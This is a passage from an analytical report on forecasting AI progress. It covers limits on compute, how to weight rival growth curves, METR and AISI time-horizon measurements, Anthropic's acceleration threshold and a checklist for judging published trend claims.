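Chips set a similar limit. New factories take years to build, and developers also need chips to serve their customers. If the largest training run uses 2% of the world's AI chips today, the number of chips required grows 3.6-fold a year and production doubles every year, the largest run would need all of them in just under seven years.

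The financial limit on compute is the hardest to estimate because it depends on what investors expect. It also links compute to adoption. JPMorgan estimated in late 2025 that the AI industry would need about $650 billion a year in revenue to earn a 10% return on the investment it expected by 2030. That would be about $540 a year from each of the 1.2 billion people who use ChatGPT weekly, only about 100 million of whom pay OpenAI anything. Businesses would have to provide much of the rest. If business use levelled off, as Mint warned in 2025 that it might, spending on compute could slow well before power or chips ran short. If business use kept rising, the financial limit would rise too, so it can't be treated as a fixed K in a logistic curve.

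These limits on the size of a training run make it easier to estimate when the current pace must end than how it will end. Growth could slow gradually as costs rise, or continue at the current pace until a developer fails to get permission for a power station. Even if compute reached a limit, ability could keep improving, because developers also find ways to get better results from the same number of operations.

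## Forecasting before the curve is known

Limits on money and electricity help forecasters estimate when growth in training compute must slow, but not how it will grow over the next few years. A forecaster will usually have several curves that fit the past about equally well and no test that rules any of them out. The forecaster then has to decide how far ahead one curve is good enough, how to combine several curves beyond that, and which future data would justify changing the forecast.

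### How far ahead an exponential is good enough

Over short periods, the choice of curve hardly changes a forecast. In the earlier example paths, horizons start at 12 hours and the first doubling takes 131 days. The paths on which each doubling takes 10% less or 10% more time than the last are within 2% of the exponential after six months and within about 25% after a year, still less than the typical error in one reading. An exponential is therefore a sensible default for forecasts of up to a year.

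The pace matters more over that period. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* makes a forecast as if it were September 2024, extending a straight line through the capability scores known then. The line slightly underestimated the next year's models. The researchers had deliberately picked the worst possible cutoff, just as reasoning models arrived, and every model that set a record afterwards was a reasoning model. A line fitted to METR's horizons since 2019 did worse over a similar period, on the eight later models that Malo and colleagues tested. A short-range forecast should therefore rely mainly on the past two or three years.

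Extrapolating from a much shorter window is risky. The forum post *Over eight months of progress in two* put the 50% horizon of Claude Mythos Preview at more than two working weeks and worked out what would follow if horizons then doubled every month, setting aside the possibility that the model was an outlier. Monthly doubling from 80 hours in April 2026 gives about 2,600 hours by September, when GPT-6 Astra's horizon was reportedly about 40 hours.

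Others argue that forecasters should depart from the trend when they know of something that will change it. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, another forum post, predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of spending on compute. Daniel Kokotajlo gave a similar reason for caution in 2025. The argument is plausible, but it is hard to say when the slowdown will start. Tenfold growth a year means a doubling every 3.6 months, the same pace reported second-hand in November 2026. The slowdown had not appeared by then, but the post's forecast runs through 2027.

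Causes can also push a trend in opposite directions. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* names slower growth in compute as a reason the trend might fall and AI-assisted research as a reason it might rise, but knowing about both isn't enough to tell which will be stronger. A cause should replace the default only when someone can estimate its size and timing without using the trend itself, as engineers can for an electricity shortage. Few causes meet that standard within a year. Over several years, the curves diverge so much that a forecaster has to consider causes, if only to decide how much weight to give each curve. When nobody can measure a relevant cause, the Lindy rule is a fallback.

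### Several curves with stated weights

Suppose a forecaster in February 2026 wants to know when horizons will reach 125 working years. In the three example paths, this takes 2.8 years with superexponential growth, 5.1 years with exponential growth and 10.5 years with slowing growth, where each doubling takes 10% longer than the last. The forecaster gives the exponential path a probability of 50%, the superexponential path 30% and the slowing path 20%. Each arrival time is also uncertain by a factor of about 1.3 either way (a standard deviation of 0.25 in the natural logarithm), because the pace and starting level are uncertain.

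The combined forecast for each date is the weighted sum of the probabilities that each path has arrived by then. The first row of the table gives the result. The other rows change only the weights, and the last row uses the weights Eli Lifland chose for the *AI 2027* forecast in 2025.

| Exponential | Superexponential | Slowing | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
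| 50% | 30% | 20% | 2.5 years | 4.9 years | 10.5 years |
| 30% | 50% | 20% | 2.3 years | 3.9 years | 10.5 years |
| 30% | 30% | 40% | 2.5 years | 5.7 years | 12.4 years |
| 45% | 45% | 10% | 2.3 years | 4.1 years | 8.1 years |

With the first set of weights, the median is December 2030, and the 80% range runs from August 2028 to August 2036. The range extends more than twice as far after the median as before it. If the slowing path had a ceiling below 125 working years, the median would stay the same, but there would be no date by which the forecaster was 90% sure. A forecast should therefore include a few percentiles and the chance of "never" rather than an average date, which would be meaningless.

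Moving 20 percentage points of weight from the exponential to another path shifts the median by 10 or 11 months. One more reading shifts it much less. In the eleven-point example, if the next model appears about three months after the last and is 50% above the fitted line, the estimated doubling time falls from 131 to 127 days and the median moves about two months earlier. The weights barely change, because all three paths predict nearly the same level three months ahead.

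A later reading shifts the weights more. To update them, the forecaster multiplies each weight by the probability of the reading on that path, then rescales the results to total 100%. A reading a year ahead that was 50% above the exponential would change weights of 50%, 30% and 20% to about 46%, 41% and 12%. This assumes that the pace on each path is known exactly. If it isn't, the weights move less.

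Averaging the predicted horizons instead of the probabilities is a mistake. After 786 days, the predicted horizon is 4,980 hours on the superexponential path and 768 and 366 hours on the other two. Their weighted average is about 1,950 hours, and the superexponential path contributes three-quarters of it despite having less than a third of the weight.

Past data barely distinguish the curves, so the weights a forecaster gives them are mostly judgment. If forecasters publish their weights, readers can substitute their own and see whether two forecasters disagree about the data or only about how likely each curve is.

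### Deciding in advance what counts as a change

After a surprising result, anyone can find a reason to call it a new trend or an outlier. Choosing a rule for deciding between the two before the result arrives leaves less room to do this.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) faced this problem in its series on AI cyberattack skills. The series, described in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, tracks the 80% time horizon on self-contained tasks such as finding and exploiting a weakness in a website. In November 2025, AISI estimated that this horizon was doubling every 8 months. In February 2026, it estimated a doubling time of 4.7 months for the period since late 2024, a growth rate 70% higher. Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then scored well above both trends. AISI said it was unclear whether these results were an isolated jump or part of a faster trend.

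AISI was right to wait, because both results arrived within a few months of each other, and readings so close together can show that the level has risen but little about the pace since. The tests were also near their limit: AISI's longest task takes an expert 12 hours, only six take eight hours or more, and Claude Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. Leaving out any one earlier model kept the 4.7-month estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months, but this doesn't check for errors in the long tasks, because all the models were tested on the same ones.

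AISI calculated that METR's 80% horizons had doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024, and that adding Claude Mythos Preview shortened the doubling time only to 4.0 months. The 80% horizon of METR's highest-scoring model is about three hours, well within the range of METR's tasks, so a large jump in general ability would probably have shown up in METR's data.

One workable rule is to check whether new models fall within the prediction limits around the fitted line. In the eleven-point example, if the trend continues, a model released six months after the last point should be within a factor of 2.6 of the line 95% of the time. If the pace of growth doubled immediately after the last point, that model would have only an even chance of exceeding the upper limit. A model released a year after the last point would have about a 95% chance of exceeding its own, slightly wider limit. If growth stopped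 completely, the odds of falling below the lower limit would be the same, provided that the forecaster also counts models that fail to set a record.

With four new models a year, there is roughly a 10% chance each year that at least one will exceed the upper limit by luck. A forecaster could therefore require a second model, released at least three months later, to exceed it too. The rule should also name the task suite, because METR's January 2026 revision of its suite raised the estimated growth rate since 2024 by 23% without any newer models.

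*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* uses simulated data to test a faster way of detecting acceleration. The researchers simulated models whose ability rose steadily until a chosen date and then sped up, and gave each model scores on a random quarter of 30 benchmarks. They then estimated the abilities from the scores and compared the slopes of two joined lines, as described earlier. This method usually detected a doubling of pace within two to three months, but it also gave a false alarm in 38% of the simulations without a doubling.

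The size of the acceleration barely affected how soon the software found it. Noise mattered far more, and raising it from half to four times the normal level made detection take about four times as long. The simulations had 40 to 120 new models a year, whereas METR's series gains about four frontier models a year, so METR's series is unlikely to give an answer in three months.

Alarms from two separate series would be better evidence than an alarm from one. If each series had a 38% false-alarm rate and their errors were independent, both would give false alarms only 14% of the time. The real rate would be higher, because the same models appear in most series.

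On real scores, adding data from before 2023 lowers the ratio of the two slopes from 1.95 to about 1.7. Neither figure reaches the threshold of two, although 1.95 nearly does. The forecaster should raise an alarm only when the ratio reaches the threshold, but should always publish the ratio with its error range.

Anthropic's threshold concerns the cause of an acceleration as well as its size. In the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a document describing the model's tests and risks, Anthropic says it is looking for a dramatic acceleration that results from AI doing AI research, such as a doubling of the pace of AI progress, or roughly two years of progress in one. Anthropic uses the overall pace only to rule this out when progress hasn't sped up, because a speedup could have other causes.

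For this model, Anthropic divided the recent slope of its capability index by the earlier slope. The ratio ranged from 1.86 to 4.3 depending on which of the three previous models marked the break, so it could be above or below two. METR's later estimate was also inconclusive, because its interval included two. A threshold is of limited use without a fixed break date and a minimum duration.

Anthropic decided that the model had not crossed its threshold mainly because, in extensive daily use, it did not seem close to replacing the company's research scientists and engineers. It also gave four reasons why the bend in its index did not reflect a doubling of the pace caused by AI:

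- Staff said in interviews that the gains Anthropic could identify came from human research. Anthropic considers this its most direct evidence, but it can't publish the details.
- The slope reflects help from earlier models, so it can't show how much the new model will speed up its successors.
- Surveyed technical staff reported that the model made them about four times as productive, but Anthropic estimated that this sped up overall progress by less than a factor of two.
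- Several early claims that the model had made a major research contribution shrank when Anthropic followed them up.

The third reason is the easiest to check. Anthropic estimates that doubling the pace of progress would require a productivity gain about ten times larger, or roughly fortyfold. If the pace of progress rises as a fixed power of productivity, a fourfold gain speeds it up by a factor of about 1.3, and a hundredfold gain by about 2.4, which is within the range of 1.6 to 5 in Thomas Kwa's model of AI research. The conclusion is therefore reasonable, but it depends on Anthropic's judgment of its own work. In July 2026, Anthropic again reported no sign of a dramatic acceleration caused by AI in either its capability index or its internal measures of research speed.

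### Data that could separate the curves

A longer series would help most, but the curves separate at time horizons that are very hard to measure. In the running example, the superexponential path takes about 22 months to reach three times the exponential path. By then, the exponential path is at about 390 hours and the superexponential path at about 1,160, or roughly ten and thirty working weeks. Until November 2026, METR's suite measured reliably only up to 16 hours.

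METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described even the enlarged suite as nearly saturated, weeks after its release. METR also found that results become more sensitive to analysis choices as the suite saturates. The measurements that should distinguish the growth curves are therefore the ones most affected by those choices.

Harder tasks need human timings, which take many hours of work to collect. Four attempts at one 390-hour task would take 1,560 hours, more than 60% of the human working time in METR's first study. Sixteen such tasks, with four attempts each, would take more than twelve working years. Expert estimates take much less work, but shared errors in them could change the shape of the trend.

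Forecasters can use a task suite for longer by following the 80% horizon, which Kwa and colleagues found to be four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon. At a doubling time of 131 days, it stays within the suite's range 9 to 11 months longer. A 99% horizon would stay in range even longer, but METR warns that measuring it would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and that a few broken ones could distort the result.

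AISI limits each attempt at a task to 2.5 million tokens, the small units of text that a model reads and writes. Without the limit, models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a horizon. However, the newest models benefit most from larger token budgets, so a fixed limit understates their abilities the most and could hide an acceleration.

AISI also runs a few larger simulated attacks on small company networks. One has 32 steps, and counting completed steps can show progress before any model finishes all of them. AISI had only two such simulations when it published its series, too few to calculate a time horizon.

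Several measures are better than one if they use different tasks and graders. AISI estimates a doubling time of 4.7 months for cyber tasks and 4.2 months for METR's software tasks. These estimates are close, which makes it less likely that the pace is specific to either set of tasks. Their closeness is much weaker evidence about the shape of the curve, because both series follow mostly the same models over the same two years.

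Measuring the causes of growth directly avoids the problem of benchmarks running out of hard tasks. Superexponential growth driven by AI research requires AI to keep increasing research output faster than new improvements become harder to find. Companies could check this by repeating the same productivity survey every few months and recording how long standard research projects take. Staff may overestimate their own gains, so timing the same kinds of work with and without AI would give more convincing evidence than surveys.

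Data on how developers allocate compute could help identify a slowdown. If recent growth came mainly from expanding reinforcement learning, it should slow as reinforcement learning's share of compute stops rising. If horizons keep doubling at the same pace after that point, the explanation was probably wrong. Outsiders would need developers to disclose this share to run the test, and developers rarely do.

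### A checklist for published claims

Five checks cover most of the mistakes in published claims about the shape of AI progress. The table applies them to Epoch AI's finding that progress had sped up and to Ge and colleagues' claim that it was levelling off.

| Check | Epoch AI | Ge and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Scale: is it the same for every curve, and does it suit the question? | Yes, with METR's horizons on a logarithmic scale | No, they scored an exponential fitted to logarithms in raw minutes |
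| Points: who chose them, and does the result change without a few? | Four versions of each dataset gave the same main conclusions | The ceiling disappears when Claude Opus 4.5 is added |
| Errors: does the fit allow for uncertain and shared errors? | No, every point counts equally | No, and the latest models dominate the fit |
| Rivals: could another shape have won? | Eight curves, but none with a ceiling | Yes, including exponentials, but the fits minimised different errors |
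| Record: did the curve predict later data? | Tested on forecasts up to a year ahead, mainly at six months | Not tested, and later models passed the ceiling |

The second check should cover any rule for excluding data points. Malo and colleagues follow METR's practice of excluding models with 50% horizons above 16 hours. This avoids unreliable readings, but once true horizons approach that limit, it removes only the high readings. The series will then seem to level off near 16 hours even if true horizons keep growing.

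The last check deserves the most weight, because a forecaster can't improve a prediction after publishing it. Malo and colleagues name dates as well as outcomes, which makes their predictions easy to check. They ask whether, by 2028, more than 18.6% of developers who build software in-house will say they are replacing paid suppliers. They write that their warning to software companies "is wrong in its strong form" if AI keeps improving while direct measures of replacement stay flat.
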